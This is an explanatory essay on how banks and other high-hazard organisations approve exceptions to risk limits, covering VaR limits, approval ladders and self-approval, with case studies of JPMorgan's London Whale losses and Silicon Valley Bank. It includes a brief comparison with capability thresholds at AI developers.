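# Approving one-off exceptions to risk limits, in banks, high-hazard industries and AI development

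## Risk limits, breaches and exceptions

A risk limit is a ceiling, set in advance, on a measurable exposure or activity. A bank may cap the amount that a trading desk stands to lose in a day, and a nuclear operator may cap the hours that a reactor runs with a safety pump out of service. Limits let staff check whether the organisation is staying within the risk it is willing to take. When someone asks to exceed a limit, the organisation can refuse, change the limit permanently, or grant an exception. An exception is permission, given in advance, to exceed a limit or omit a requirement in one case for a stated time. Engineers and regulators often call this a waiver.

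Banks, nuclear operators, airlines, space agencies and now developers of advanced AI models all handle requests for one-off exceptions to risk limits. Most of the vocabulary comes from banking, where supervisors have written at length about how firms should set and monitor limits.

### From risk appetite to a desk's limit

A bank's risk limits start with its board. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, defines risk appetite in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) as the total amount and kinds of risk that a firm is willing to take to reach its objectives. Appetite falls within risk capacity, the most risk the firm could carry before it ran short of regulatory capital or liquidity or failed in its obligations to depositors and others. Risk limits divide the appetite among business lines, legal entities and types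 of risk. Because a bank normally sets its appetite below its capacity, one desk can exceed its limit without bringing the bank close to failure. This makes exceptions tolerable, but also easy to approve with too little scrutiny.

Suppose a board accepts a group limit of $100m on a measure called value at risk. Management gives $60m of this to the trading division, and the division's risk managers give $10m of that to a desk that trades corporate bonds. The bond traders can then watch their own $10m limit without ever needing to think about the group's.

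In a real bank, more people are involved in setting limits. Goldman Sachs' *Form 10-Q* (2026), the bank's quarterly report to the US securities regulator, describes three bodies that approve or set them. The board approves the limits in the bank's risk appetite statement. Within the board's totals, a committee under the chief risk officer approves limits for the firm, its businesses and its products. A market risk department sets limits for certain desks.

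### Value at risk

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio is estimated not to exceed over a set period at a stated probability. Goldman Sachs typically uses a one-day period and a 95% probability, so a desk with a VaR of $10m should lose less than $10m on about nineteen trading days out of twenty. VaR does not measure how large the loss could be on the remaining days.

Goldman calculates VaR by working out what its current positions would have gained or lost under market moves from the past five years. If it used 1,000 such moves and weighted them equally, the 95% VaR would be roughly the fiftieth-largest loss. But Goldman gives recent days more weight so that the estimate follows current conditions, so its VaR rises when markets become more volatile, even if the bank hasn't traded.

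The VaR of a whole bank is usually less than the sum of the VaRs of its parts, because the parts rarely all lose money on the same day. From April to June 2026 Goldman's average daily VaR was $82m for interest rates, $65m for equities, $30m for commodities and $19m for currencies. Those come to $196m, yet VaR for the whole firm averaged $120m. A bank can therefore set desk limits that total more than the division's limit, as *Limit framework* in the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, points out. Otherwise the limits would be tighter than the bank intended. The trading division with the $60m limit, for example, might give its desks limits that sum to $90m. This works as long as the desks' losses stay only loosely related. If markets start to move together, the division can go over $60m while every desk is still under its own limit.

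### Breaches and exceptions

A breach is a state in which the measured exposure is above the limit, whether or not anyone allowed it. For example, a bond desk with a value at risk (VaR) of $8m and a limit of $10m is not in breach. Desks can come to breach their limits in different ways.

If market volatility rises by half, the desk's VaR rises to about $12m, even though its positions are the same as last week. VaR could also reach $12m in calm markets if the traders bought more bonds. The VaR is the same in both cases, but in the first the market moved and in the second the desk decided to take more risk.

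In Luxembourg, where many investment funds are legally based, the financial regulator distinguishes between passive and active breaches of a fund's investment rules in a circular that took effect in January 2025 (CSSF, 2024). According to a law firm's summary, CMS's *Reform of Circular 02/77 on NAV calculation errors and investment breaches*, a passive breach comes from events beyond the fund's control, such as a fall in market prices. An active breach comes from a decision to buy or sell, or from a failure to act when the fund could have foreseen and avoided the breach. So if a manager watches an exposure rise towards its limit for two weeks and does nothing, the resulting breach is active even if market movements caused the rise. The Central Bank of Bahrain makes a similar distinction by requiring a written report of any breach with a cause other than market movement (CBB, 2012).

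The two causes often occur together. Goldman's average VaR was higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier because the bank had larger exposures and markets were more volatile. It was also higher than in the first quarter of 2026, even though the bank had reduced its exposures. A risk department can separate the two effects by recalculating VaR for last week's positions using this week's market data. Any increase this produces is due to the market, and the rest of the change is due to trades.

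An exception differs from both kinds of breach because the bank approves the exposure before taking it on. Suppose the head of the bond desk learns on Monday that a client wants to sell a large block of bonds on Thursday. She asks for permission to let VaR rise to $12m for ten days while her traders find buyers, and someone with the authority to approve this agrees. On Friday the desk's VaR is $12m, as in the other two examples, but here the bank has chosen the exposure and knows when it should end. If the bank gives permission by raising the limit to $12m for the ten days and then returning it to $10m, the exception is a temporary limit increase.

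Banks also use "exception" in an unrelated sense. Goldman Sachs and others call it a "VaR exception" when a day's trading loss exceeds the VaR estimate. Goldman had one in the first half of 2026. In the same six months it also exceeded its firmwide VaR limit once, meaning that the estimate itself was higher than the bank allowed.

### Early warnings and the three lines

Many firms set an "amber" level below the "red" limit so that they learn of a rising exposure before it reaches the limit. *Managing Risk in Cards Portfolios* (Eder, Labonne and colleagues, 2024) examines how this works in practice, using the monthly risk reports that four large American banks prepared on their credit card businesses between 2014 and 2021. Each bank tracked between 40 and 150 measures. In an illustration from the paper, amber is set at 1.2% and red at 1.4%. Crossing amber generally brings closer monitoring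 and gives managers time to plan before the measure reaches red.

The banks mostly stayed well below the red level, and tended to aim for 70 to 80% of it in ordinary times. The researchers never saw more than a couple of breaches in a month. A measure at 90 to 100% of its red level was about six times as likely to be in breach the following month as one at 80 to 90%.

Banks commonly divide responsibility for managing risk among three lines. The first line takes the risk. At Goldman, it includes the revenue-earning units, engineering and the corporate treasury. The second line is the risk function, which sets and checks limits and challenges the first. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the arrangement works. At the four card lenders, a business line could not change its own threshold without the second line's agreement.

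This division only helps if the second line can safely refuse a request. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its guidelines for large banks (2023 edition) tie the second line's independence to the reporting structure. They require that no front-line executive oversee the risk unit, that the head of risk have unrestricted access to the board, and that the board or its risk committee approve that person's appointment, removal and pay.

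### Why organisations allow exceptions

The people who set a risk limit cannot foresee everything that will happen while it applies. The Financial Stability Board accepts this and asks banks to have frameworks that can adapt, so that a business line can exceed its limit to take up an opportunity while the institution stays within its overall risk appetite. The bank might reduce risk elsewhere, or lend the desk some of the limit that another desk is not using. In the example, if the trading division's VaR is $48m against a limit of $60m, there is room for the bond desk's extra $4m even if all of it adds to the division's total. The desk would exceed its own limit, but total risk would stay within what the board agreed to. American supervisors take a similar view. An OCC handbook that Eder and colleagues quote describes limits as "tools that management can adjust when conditions or risk appetites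 change", and says banks should have a process for authorising and documenting exceptions.

Some limits are deliberately set below the most risk a firm would accept. Goldman Sachs sets certain limits this way, and expects to adjust them from time to time, because this makes traders and risk managers talk to each other. A request to exceed such a limit is a normal part of how it works.

Strict compliance with a limit can also do harm. After the jump in volatility, the bond desk has a VaR of $12m and must cut its positions by about a sixth to get back to $10m. If it has to do so at once, it sells into a bad market, possibly alongside other firms with similar limits, and turns a paper loss into a real one. Under Luxembourg's rules, funds must correct active breaches immediately but passive ones in the investors' best interests, which need not mean the same day, according to *Key takeaways from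 CSSF Circular 24/856*, a summary by the fund-services company IQ-EQ. Similarly, shutting down a nuclear reactor puts demands on equipment and operators, so if a repair needs two hours more than the rules allow, keeping the reactor running until it is finished may be safer.

Cases of this kind come in clusters. Goldman exceeded its trading risk limits 16 times in the first half of 2020, as the pandemic disrupted markets, and temporarily raised its firmwide VaR limit, according to Risk.net's *Goldman breached VAR limit 16 times in H1*. After the American tariff announcement of April 2025, Energy Risk's *Tariff turmoil tests limits of market risk playbooks* reported a need for "more dynamic risk limits". A limit that rose automatically with volatility would spare banks many requests for exceptions, but it would also let them keep their full positions when those positions can lose the most.

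### The argument for holding the limit

The opposing view is that a limit is valuable because people set it before they were under pressure to exceed it. In January nobody knows which trade will be at stake, so the board can weigh the risk fairly calmly. By June a client is waiting, a deadline is close, and the desk head's bonus may depend on the answer. She also knows more about the trade than anyone who might refuse her. If the bank reopens the question each time under those conditions, the limit it set in January has little effect.

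This gets worse once the bond desk learns that it can have $12m whenever it asks. Its traders will then plan around $12m, so the written limit of $10m will no longer constrain them, and their next request will be for $14m.

Market-driven breaches also deserve less leniency than their name suggests. When VaR rises from $8m to $12m on unchanged positions, the traders have done nothing wrong, but the desk stands to lose more than before. Goldman Sachs notes that VaR works best when markets do not shift suddenly. Sudden shifts tend to cause these breaches, so the bank has to decide whether to tolerate a high VaR when it has least reason to trust the figure.

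In the card study, Eder and colleagues found that banks were significantly more likely to change a threshold in the month after a breach, and also once a measure had passed 90% of its red level. They describe the business line's part in this as "moving the goalpost", and note that changing a threshold to accommodate a breach removes the warning. But after most breaches, the banks left the threshold unchanged and responded in other ways, such as by tightening lending standards. I would not read too much into this in either direction, because card balances move slowly, four banks is a small sample, and a threshold moved after a breach may have been wrong to begin with.

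Much of the disagreement depends on what a request contains. If it includes facts that the people who set the limit did not have, such as that buyers are already lined up for a client's block of bonds, then keeping to the old limit ignores useful information. If it contains only a stronger wish to take a risk that they had already considered, the limit is working as intended when it blocks the request. Most requests contain some of each, and the person asking is badly placed to tell them apart.

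### Capability thresholds

AI developers use a similar device called a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability in a model at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. An example is the ability to help people with modest skills make a known chemical weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes an "if-then" structure in which, if a model has the ability, the developer must assess it more closely and protect it better before going further. The developer then judges whether the risk that remains after safeguards are applied is low enough to release the model or continue training it. A desk that exceeds its VaR limit is supposed to come back under it, but a model that crosses a capability threshold usually stays above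 it and the developer strengthens the safeguards instead, so an exception here would mean going ahead without some of the required safeguards. AI developers also rely largely on qualitative estimates and expert opinion, whereas a bank calculates VaR every day by a fixed method and nuclear engineers can often draw on records of how frequently components fail. A developer under pressure may therefore never need to ask for an exception, because it can conclude that the model has not reached the threshold.

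## Telling a temporary exception from a changed limit or a changed measurement

Whoever receives a request to exceed a risk limit should first work out what it would change. A trading desk may want to exceed its limit for a few days, or to have the limit raised permanently. It may also propose that the bank keep the limit but change how it measures the desk's risk, so that the measured figure is lower. These changes look much the same in a risk report, because in each case the desk is no longer in breach. But they allow different amounts of risk for different lengths of time, and different people need to judge them.

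### Four kinds of request

The bond desk in the earlier example has a $10m VaR limit, and a client's bonds would push its VaR to $12m. The head of the desk could ask for any of four things.

| Request | Limit | VaR reported against it | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary limit increase | $12m for ten days | $12m | The desk sells the bonds and the limit returns to $10m |
| Permanent new limit | $12m | $12m | The desk can stay at $12m |
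| New model or assumption | $10m | $9m | The desk can add bonds until the new model shows $10m |
| Reclassification | $10m | $8m | The client's bonds sit in another book, under another limit or none |

A temporary increase lets a desk exceed its usual risk limit once, without changing the bank's view of how much risk the desk should normally take. The people who set the limit are the natural ones to approve the increase, since they know what the limit was for. At JPMorgan Chase in 2012, a "one-off approval" raised a limit for a limited period and had to come from whoever had set the original limit, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a staff report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations on the bank's trading losses that year.

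A permanent new limit changes how the bank divides its risk appetite. If the bond desk's limit rises permanently to $12m, the trading division must take the extra $2m from another desk or rely more heavily on its desks not losing money on the same day. Whoever divides the total should make that decision. They need to know whether the desk's business has grown, and one client's block of bonds is weak evidence of that.

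A new model needs a reviewer who can check the mathematics and has no stake in the result. At JPMorgan this was the Model Review Group, part of the risk division. American rules also required a bank to get written approval from its supervisor, the OCC, for any model used to calculate its regulatory capital, but not for one used only to manage risk internally. A model reviewer can judge only whether $9m is a better estimate than $12m. The people who set the limit should decide whether the desk can then buy more bonds, so a model change that affects a limit needs their approval as well.

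Reclassification moves an exposure to a category the limit doesn't cover. The desk might book the client's bonds as a long-term investment. Finance or risk staff who define the books can judge whether the bonds belong there. The person responsible for the limit on the receiving book also has to agree, because that book now carries the risk.

### How a changed measurement avoids the exception procedure

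An exception procedure starts when an exposure is above its limit or about to go above it. If a new model puts the bond desk's VaR at $9m, there is no excess, so nobody has a breach to report or an exception to sign, and there is no expiry date after which the decision must be reviewed. The decision goes to model reviewers, who may not know that a desk is waiting for their answer. Reclassification has the same effect, though it may look like routine bookkeeping.

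Banks do have good reasons to change their models. One that overstates risk makes a desk turn away business that the board was willing to accept, and it would be odd to keep using a bad estimate only because a better one happens to be lower. The difficulty is that a limit has meaning only in combination with the model behind it. Suppose that a new model gives half the VaR of the old one for the same bonds. A $10m limit now permits positions that the old model would have put at $20m, so the bank has doubled the desk's room without anyone deciding to do so. To keep the permitted positions about the same, it has to rescale the limit:

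new limit = old limit × (VaR of today's positions under the new model ÷ VaR of the same positions under the old model)

Here that gives $5m. The ratio will vary with the positions, so a bank would want to calculate it over many days.

There is an argument for leaving the limit at $10m. If the board meant $10m of actual losses, and the old model exaggerated losses, the desk has had less room than the board intended. But if the board based the $10m on the desk's past VaR, which came from the old model, the limit should fall along with measured VaR. The board should decide between these options before the desk starts using the extra room.

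### What a complete request contains

JPMorgan's policy in 2012 specified what a notice of a breach should include: a description of the excess, the amount of the limit, the exposure and the percentage by which it was over, and the number of days in a row. This tells the reader how big the breach is. Someone deciding whether to permit it needs to know more. For the bond desk, a complete request would cover:

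- **The limit and its purpose.** The desk has a limit of $10m on one-day VaR, which keeps its likely losses within the trading division's share of the bank's risk.
- **The excess.** VaR would reach $12m, or 20% over the limit, for ten days from Thursday.
- **The reason.** A client wants to sell a large block of bonds. The desk should explain what has changed since the bank set the limit.
- **The alternatives.** The desk could buy half the block, hedge part of it, borrow room that another desk is not using, or turn the client down.
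- **The loss if it goes wrong.** The desk should estimate its loss in a specific bad case, such as the buyers withdrawing while bond prices fall sharply.
- **The way back under the limit.** This means who will buy the bonds and by when, and what the desk will sell if they don't.
- **Earlier requests.** The approver should see how often the desk has asked before, and whether it came back under the limit on time.

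The way back is the most useful item for telling which kind of request this is. If the desk plans to return to $10m by selling bonds, it wants a temporary increase. If it plans to wait for a new model, it wants a changed measurement, plus a temporary increase to cover the wait. JPMorgan's chief executive approved a request of the second kind in January 2012.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350bn of the bank's excess deposits. One of its teams, in London, traded credit derivatives, which work somewhat like insurance in that one side pays a regular premium and the other pays out if a company defaults. The bank described this portfolio as a hedge against borrowers getting into trouble. During 2011, the net amount of debt that its contracts covered grew from $4bn to $51bn. The positions of its main trader, Bruno Iksil, later became so large that others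 in the market called him the London Whale.

In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily and determines how much capital a bank must hold. Banks usually do this by selling risky positions. Iksil's supervisor sent the head of the office, Ina Drew, a plan to cut the total by $13bn, but $7bn of the cut would come from changes to models and only $2bn from making the portfolio smaller. The traders then bought contracts meant to offset their existing ones, which made the portfolio even larger.

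Within three months, the portfolio breached all five kinds of limit or warning level that the office had. Two of them measured sensitivity to credit premiums, the price of insuring against default.

| First breach in 2012 | Measure | Size of the breach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | Loss if credit premiums rose by 0.01 percentage points, on positions revalued daily (limit $5m) | $5.8m, then $18.7m by 9 February | The breach continued until the bank dropped the limit in May |
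| 16 January | VaR (limits $95m for the office and $125m for the whole bank) | Both over for four days | Temporary increases, then a new model |
| 22 March | Loss if credit premiums rose by a tenth | Over until 30 April | Drew stopped trading the next day, but the positions stayed |
| 26 March | Actual loss over five days (warning level $70m) | More than $180m by 29 March | The warning did not require anyone to cut positions |
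| 29 March | Loss in imagined crises | Over throughout April | The breach continued |

Altogether, the office exceeded its limits and warning levels more than 330 times between January and April.

#### The temporary increase

The bank had warning of the VaR breach. On 9 January its total VaR was $123m against a limit of $125m, and Drew asked her market risk officer why her office's share was so high. He explained that the traders had been adding positions. Neither of them told the traders to stop, and a week later the office exceeded its own limit and pushed the bank over the bank-wide limit.

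On 20 January the office's chief risk officer wrote to John Hogan, the bank's chief risk officer, about two remedies. The traders were making offsetting trades every day and, "most importantly", a new VaR model was close to approval and would cut the portfolio's VaR by 44%. Three days later, the bank's risk reporting group asked Hogan and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, to raise the bank's limit from $125m to $140m until 31 January, or until the new model arrived if that was sooner. Both replied "I approve." Drew approved an increase in her own office's limit, from $95m to $105m.

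This exception was sound in form, since it raised the limit by 12% for about a week and had the two approvals that the bank's rules required. But the plan for getting back under the limit depended on the new model. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations could find no significant step that the bank took to reduce VaR apart from changing the way it was calculated. The passages of the request that the report quotes also contain no estimate of what the portfolio could lose and no alternative to the increase, although the portfolio had been losing money all month. Dimon told investigators that he could normally make such a decision in seconds, relying on his risk staff.

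The traders kept buying. By 27 January the office was above even its temporary limit of $105m.

#### The new model

The Model Review Group approved the new model on 30 January, and the bank applied it to the positions of 27 January. This cut the office's VaR for that day from $132m to $66m. The office went from $37m above its ordinary limit to $29m below it without selling anything.

The analyst who built the model worked with the traders and had never designed a VaR model before. He told the investigators that he felt rushed, and Iksil's supervisor had urged him to keep up the pressure on the model reviewers. The reviewers noticed that someone had to enter data into spreadsheets by hand for the calculation. They asked for improvements but set no deadline, and the office never finished them. JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but this time it did little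 testing. Its own investigators later found calculation errors, one of which had probably halved the model's estimate of volatility. The bank also failed to get the OCC's approval, which the Senate report says it needed.

The bank did not lower the office's limit when it changed the model. By the formula above, it would have had to cut the limit from $95m to about $48m to leave the office with the same room. Someone recommended a cut to $70m, equivalent to $140m on the old model, but the bank did not adopt it. The portfolio then tripled in size, to $157bn by the end of March, yet the office never breached its VaR limit again. On 6 April the new model showed a VaR of $68m, while the old one would have shown $192m, twice the office's limit and well above the limit for the entire bank.

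The office's risk managers suggested temporarily raising the $5m limit on sensitivity to credit premiums to $20m or more. In March the bank's risk department asked the two responsible managers to approve a temporary increase, but neither did. Nobody made the traders reduce their positions either, and by mid-April the exposure was more than ten times over the limit. When Drew heard about the breach in February, she replied that she did not remember the limit and that it was "old and outdated". The bank left the limit in place without enforcing it or granting an exception.

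#### Moving contracts between books

The office tried reclassification too. In early March the bank's model group calculated that the portfolio could lose $6.3bn over a year of severe market stress. The office's market risk officer told the traders that the numbers looked "like garbage". Two weeks later, the analyst who had built the VaR model proposed a way to reduce both this figure and another used in calculating the bank's capital requirement. The portfolio consisted of two books with different formulas, and he suggested dividing the contracts between them in whatever way gave the lowest total. He called the split "a matter of labeling for the capital calculations". A colleague in the model group warned him not to put such things in email.

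By the end of March they had reached a compromise. He could divide existing and new contracts between the books to minimise the total, but once a contract was in a book it had to stay there. This prevented the office from moving contracts back and forth as the formulas became more or less favourable. The initial choice of book still depended on its effect on the total rather than on what the contract was. The dispute was about capital, but a desk could use the same method to get under a trading limit.

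On 23 March, Drew ordered the traders to stop. Reported losses on the portfolio were $719m for the first quarter, $2bn by May, $4.4bn by the end of June and at least $6.2bn by the end of the year. The final figure was close to the $6.3bn estimate partly by luck, since the estimate described an extreme year and was not a forecast. Still, the risk officer who dismissed the estimate had found a loss of that size very hard to imagine.

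### JPMorgan's explanation

The bank denied that it had changed the model to give its traders more room. It told Senate investigators that the work had taken more than a year, that new international capital rules had prompted it, and that the old model was too conservative. In a presentation to investors, *CIO Task Force Update*, the bank said the new model had gone through a proper process and been approved by an "independent Model Review Group". It also acknowledged that management had approved the temporary increase because they expected the new model to lower VaR.

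Some of the evidence supports this account. The plan to change the models dates from December, so the traders did not invent it to get out of the VaR breach in January. The old model's estimates may well have been too high. JPMorgan's losses should have exceeded its VaR estimate on about twelve days a year, but according to the analyst they had not done so once in the previous year. The Senate report accepts that the office's staff wanted lower numbers partly because they believed the existing ones were wrong.

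But even if an old model overstates risk, the new one may still be wrong. In his written description of the method, the analyst had expected it to produce higher VaR figures, and he said he was very surprised when investigators told him it had halved the office's VaR. A fall of that size should have led someone to find the cause before using the model. JPMorgan's internal task force later found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of pressure from the office, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook flaws. The bank withdrew the model in May 2012 and brought back the old one. It later switched again, and *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013), a news story republished by the campaign group Better Markets, counted at least four models for the portfolio since January 2012.

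JPMorgan had a weaker explanation for leaving the limit unchanged. It said that the office was reviewing all its limits and would reach this one in March. Drew told investigators that "everything can't happen at once". Yet the bank changed the model within days of the breach, and the review of limits was still unfinished when the trading stopped. Dimon told Congress that the new model had let the traders take more risk and had contributed to the losses.

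He also said that the bank meant a breach to start a conversation, not to force an automatic sale. This approach has some merit, since forced sales can be costly. But the bank's written policy was stricter, requiring a unit in breach to reduce its exposure immediately unless it had a one-off approval. The investigators found that the conversations in early 2012 were mostly about where to reset the limits or how to replace them, with little discussion of the trades.

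The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations argues that enforcing the VaR limit in January would have reduced the losses and might have prevented them. This is uncertain, because the office ignored its other limits for months and might have ignored this one too. But the VaR limit did seem to constrain the traders. Iksil wrote in March that the need to reduce VaR was one of the things that had kept him from taking a larger position in January. He took the larger position after the new model removed that obstacle.

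JPMorgan sent the OCC routine notices about both the breaches and the new model, but the OCC asked no questions. At a Senate hearing the following year, an OCC official agreed that the new risk measurements should have been a red flag, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* (2013). Investors knew less, and the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses*, a briefing for members of Congress, raised the concern that the bank had not adequately disclosed what the change in its reported VaR meant for its risk. An outsider who saw only that VaR had fallen could reasonably have concluded that the office had reduced its positions.

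### Silicon Valley Bank

A bank can lower its measured risk by changing a single assumption. Silicon Valley Bank held a large amount of long-dated bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and funded them with deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its collapse found that the bank had breached its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank began to assume that its deposits would stay for longer. Longer-lasting deposits better match long-dated bonds, so its model showed less interest-rate risk, although the bank had not sold or hedged anything. The reviewers considered the new assumption poorly supported, given how fast the deposits had grown and how quickly interest rates were rising. In March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40bn in a day, and the bank failed.

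The bank kept its existing model, so a rule requiring approval only for new models would not have covered this change. An approval rule has to cover any input change that brings a measured exposure back under its limit.

### A test for incoming requests

An approver can tell the four kinds of request apart by imagining that the request is granted and that nobody then buys or sells anything.

1. **Does the reported exposure fall?** If it does, the request is for a new measurement or a reclassification, whatever its title. If the exposure has moved to another book, it is a reclassification. If it is in the same book but the bank calculates it differently, it is a new measurement.
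2. **If the exposure stays the same, does the old limit return on a fixed date?** If not, the request is for a permanent new limit.
3. **If the old limit does return, what will bring the exposure back under it?** A sale or a hedge makes the request a temporary increase. If the answer is a new model, a new assumption or a different book, the approver has two requests to consider, and should settle the one about measurement before granting extra room.

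The request that Dimon and Hogan approved on 23 January 2012 had a fixed date, so it would have passed the second question. The answer to the third was a model that the reviewers had not yet approved.

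## Who may approve an exception, and the problem of self-approval

A bank has to decide who may grant a temporary limit increase. The board cannot consider every request itself, since its risk committee may meet only every few weeks and the bond desk's client wants to sell on Thursday. So the board gives certain executives delegated authority to approve exceptions up to a certain size, and they pass some of this authority to people below them. If someone approves more than their authority allows, the desk has no valid exception, and any excess over its limit is an ordinary breach.

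### An approval ladder

Larger exceptions go to more senior people mainly because they affect more of the bank. An extra $500,000 of VaR on the bond desk matters little to anyone else, but an extra $5m might use up room that the trading division had promised to other desks, and the risk officer who covers only the bond desk can't judge whether that is worthwhile. Longer exceptions also go to more senior people, because prices have more time to move against the desk and because an increase that lasts six months starts to resemble a permanent new limit.

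For the desk's $10m limit, a bank might use a ladder like this one:

| Approver | Most they may add to the limit | Highest VaR they may permit | Longest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk officer for the desk | 10% | $11m | Ten days |
| Chief risk officer | 25% | $12.5m | Three months |
| Board's risk committee | More than 25% | Above $12.5m | Longer than three months |

A request must be within the approver's authority on both size and time. The head of the bond desk wants $12m for ten days. That is short enough for the risk officer to approve, but the amount is 20% over the limit, which is too much, so the request goes to the chief risk officer. A request for $10.5m for two months would also go to the chief risk officer, because it is too long.

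The approver also has to check the limits above the desk's. If the trading division's VaR is already $59.5m against its limit of $60m, an extra $1m for the bond desk could put the whole division in breach. The risk officer may add $1m to the desk's limit but can't change the division's, so the request has to go to someone who can. Most banks seem to work this way. *Concentration Limit Frameworks and Linkages to Risk Appetite* (2024) reports a survey by the International Association of Credit Portfolio Managers, a trade association, of its members' limits on lending to particular borrowers, industries and countries. Most firms require an exposure to meet the limits at every level, while 14% let one limit override the others.

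When a request goes to a more senior approver, that person sees more of the bank but knows less about the trade and has less time for it. In the London Whale case, for example, JPMorgan's chief executive relied on his risk staff. If the risk officer's authority is too limited, the chief risk officer will receive dozens of minor requests and may start approving them out of habit. A bank can reduce these problems by requiring the risk officer to write a recommendation on every request that goes higher, so that someone who knows the desk has examined it.

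### Split requests

Suppose the head of the desk doesn't want to go to the chief risk officer. On Monday she asks the risk officer for a 10% increase, which takes the limit from $10m to $11m. On Wednesday she asks for another 10%. If the bank measures each increase from the last approved level, the second also falls within the risk officer's authority, and the limit becomes:

$10m × 1.10 × 1.10 = $12.1m

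Together, the two increases raise the limit 21% above its original level, so the chief risk officer should decide whether to approve them. A third would bring the limit to $13.3m, which only the board's risk committee should be able to approve. If each increase were assessed separately, eight of them would more than double the desk's original limit without anyone above the risk officer having to agree.

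The bank can prevent this by measuring every request from the original limit:

total increase = (proposed temporary limit ÷ original limit) − 1

The risk officer can then never take the desk above $11m, however many requests the desk makes. The original limit should change only when the people who allocate the bank's risk appetite change it permanently. Otherwise an approver could get around the rule by calling the first increase permanent and starting again from $11m.

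Requests can also be split between desks. The bond desk could take half of the client's bonds and ask for $11m, while a neighbouring desk with the same limit takes the other half and asks its own risk officer for another $11m. Each request is small, but both halves would lose money together, so the bank has taken on nearly the same risk as if one desk had bought all the bonds. Approvers should therefore add up requests that come from the same client, trade or market view, and they need one exception register for all the desks because otherwise neither risk officer would know about the other request.

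Splitting isn't always deliberate. The client might have offered half the bonds on Monday and the rest on Wednesday. The second request goes to the chief risk officer regardless of motive, because the total is now larger, and the desk can explain why the request came in two parts.

### What the regulatory texts require

The main texts on bank governance are more specific about who sets limits than about who may let a desk exceed them. Under the Financial Stability Board's 2013 principles, the board develops the bank's risk appetite statement with the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer, then approves it. The chief risk officer independently monitors the limits on business lines and promptly reports any material breach to the board and the chief executive. The heads of the business lines are responsible for staying within their limits.

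In *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, says that a chief risk officer should be independent and have no responsibility for any business that earns revenue. If a bank removes its chief risk officer, it should announce this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The committee also expects banks, even small ones, to follow the "four eyes principle", under which more than one person takes part in key management decisions. One person therefore cannot approve an exception alone if it is important enough to count as a key decision.

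The OCC's guidelines for large American banks are the most detailed of the three. The risk function designs a written framework, and the board or its risk committee approves it. The framework must include the powers that the board delegates to executives and management committees, so an approval ladder would naturally go there. The risk function sets the limits on concentrations of risk, while front-line units set their own limits in written policies. Together, the unit limits must keep the bank within the limits in its risk appetite statement.

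The guidelines also require a bank to grade breaches by severity, have rules for whom to tell, and describe in writing how it will resolve each one. But they do not specify who may approve an exception in advance. A bank could arguably follow them while letting the head of trading, whose division wrote the bond desk's limit, approve the desk's request to exceed it.

These guidelines may soon apply to far fewer banks. They cover banks with average total assets of at least $50bn, and in December 2025 the OCC proposed raising this threshold to $700bn. That would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The OCC argued in its Federal Register notice (2025) that such prescriptive standards may be justified only for the largest and most complex banks, and that others should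 be free to design arrangements that suit them. It would keep the power to apply the guidelines to a smaller bank whose operations were highly complex or unusually risky. The OCC also asked whether to give banks more flexibility in dividing work between the front line, the risk function and internal audit, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*.

The $50bn threshold still stood in late August 2026, and the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) listed no final version of the change by early October. But the OCC has narrowed the grounds on which its examiners can formally criticise a bank. Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine "Unsafe Or Unsound Practices"* reports that, under a rule that takes effect in November 2026, examiners must find either a violation of law or a departure from prudent practice that has caused, or could reasonably cause, material financial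 harm. An examiner who finds that a bank lets desk heads approve their own small exceptions might be able to offer only informal feedback, which the bank doesn't have to report to its board. Banks will therefore have to rely more on their own rules about who can approve exceptions.

### What banks do

Marcia Banks (2024), deputy executive director of the IACPM, presented the association's survey results for 52 firms, 49 of them banks and the rest insurers or reinsurers. The board reviewed and approved limits at 63% of the firms in the Americas, 71% in Asia and the Pacific, and 79% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, or about 37 of the 52 firms overall.

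Some firms in the survey, mostly large ones in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, let their exposure to a client exceed the normal limit for a business reason, such as financing the move to cleaner energy. The board approves each case individually. The survey gives no figures for how often this happens or who approves smaller excesses.

Most firms treat most of their limits as "hard", which in this survey means that a breach requires a plan to reduce or offset the exposure. Breaching a "soft" limit requires only a discussion with the chief risk officer or other senior managers. For limits on a single corporate borrower, 80% of firms had hard limits and 14% had soft ones.

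The head of origination, who runs the business that makes the loans, helps develop and carry out the plan at 67% of the firms with more than $500bn in assets and 84% of the smaller ones. The chief risk officer does so at fewer than a quarter of firms in either group. This is reasonable because the people who made a loan know the borrower and can find out whether the borrower would accept a smaller loan. But the head of origination is also typically among those who decide whether to go ahead with the plan. If the plan is to let a loan shrink over two years, approving it amounts to approving a two-year exception. Many firms require several approvals, which helps if at least one comes from outside the business.

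### Four forms of self-approval

An approval ladder matches a request with someone senior enough to judge it, but that person may not be free to refuse. In the simplest form of self-approval, the requester also signs as approver. This can happen when the head of the bond desk has authority to approve small excesses, or is standing in for an approver on holiday. An auditor can catch this easily because the same name appears twice on the form. A bank should name deputies for its approvers in advance and choose them from the risk function.

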